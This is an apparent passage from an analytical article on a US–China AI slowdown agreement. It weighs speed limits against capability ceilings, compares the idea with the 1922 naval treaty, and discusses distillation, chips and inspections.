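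The less comfortable reading is that China would use a slowdown to catch up. American models would still be on sale, so Chinese laboratories could keep distilling them, and Huawei could keep improving its chips. Even if China obeyed every rule on training, it might come out of a long slowdown in a stronger position.

How much China caught up would depend on the type of limit. If both countries went at half speed, China would stay six months of ordinary progress behind, and would need a year to cover that distance at that speed. If they agreed on a ceiling at the level of today's best American models, China could continue at full speed until it reached the ceiling six months later, which would end the American lead. Washington would therefore prefer the first arrangement and Beijing the second. OpenAI's proposed thresholds are ceilings, so they would tend to favour China if they bound both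 countries.

Agreements that freeze a lead can work for a time. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, which kept Japan in third place but stopped a battleship race it could not afford. The navies then competed to build cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Twelve years would be a very long slowdown in AI, so even a treaty that China eventually abandoned might last long enough to be useful.

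The worry about chips matters least if the slowdown is short, because Huawei is too far behind Nvidia to catch up in a year or two. Distillation is a more serious problem, because it could close much of the gap in models within months. An agreement would have to cover it, perhaps by making each government responsible for stopping its companies from copying the other country's models.

China would also want something in return, most obviously more chips. Those chips would make it a closer competitor if the agreement broke down and the race resumed. The United States could offer other things, such as lower tariffs, help with safety research or a limit on its own military use of AI.

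China's answer to a specific proposal would reveal more about its aims than speeches would. If it mainly fears losing control of AI, it might let inspectors count its chips while it is still behind, but if it mainly wants to catch up, it would be more likely to demand an end to export controls first and put off inspections. Trump will have a chance to make such a proposal when he meets Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but he has shown no sign of wanting to.
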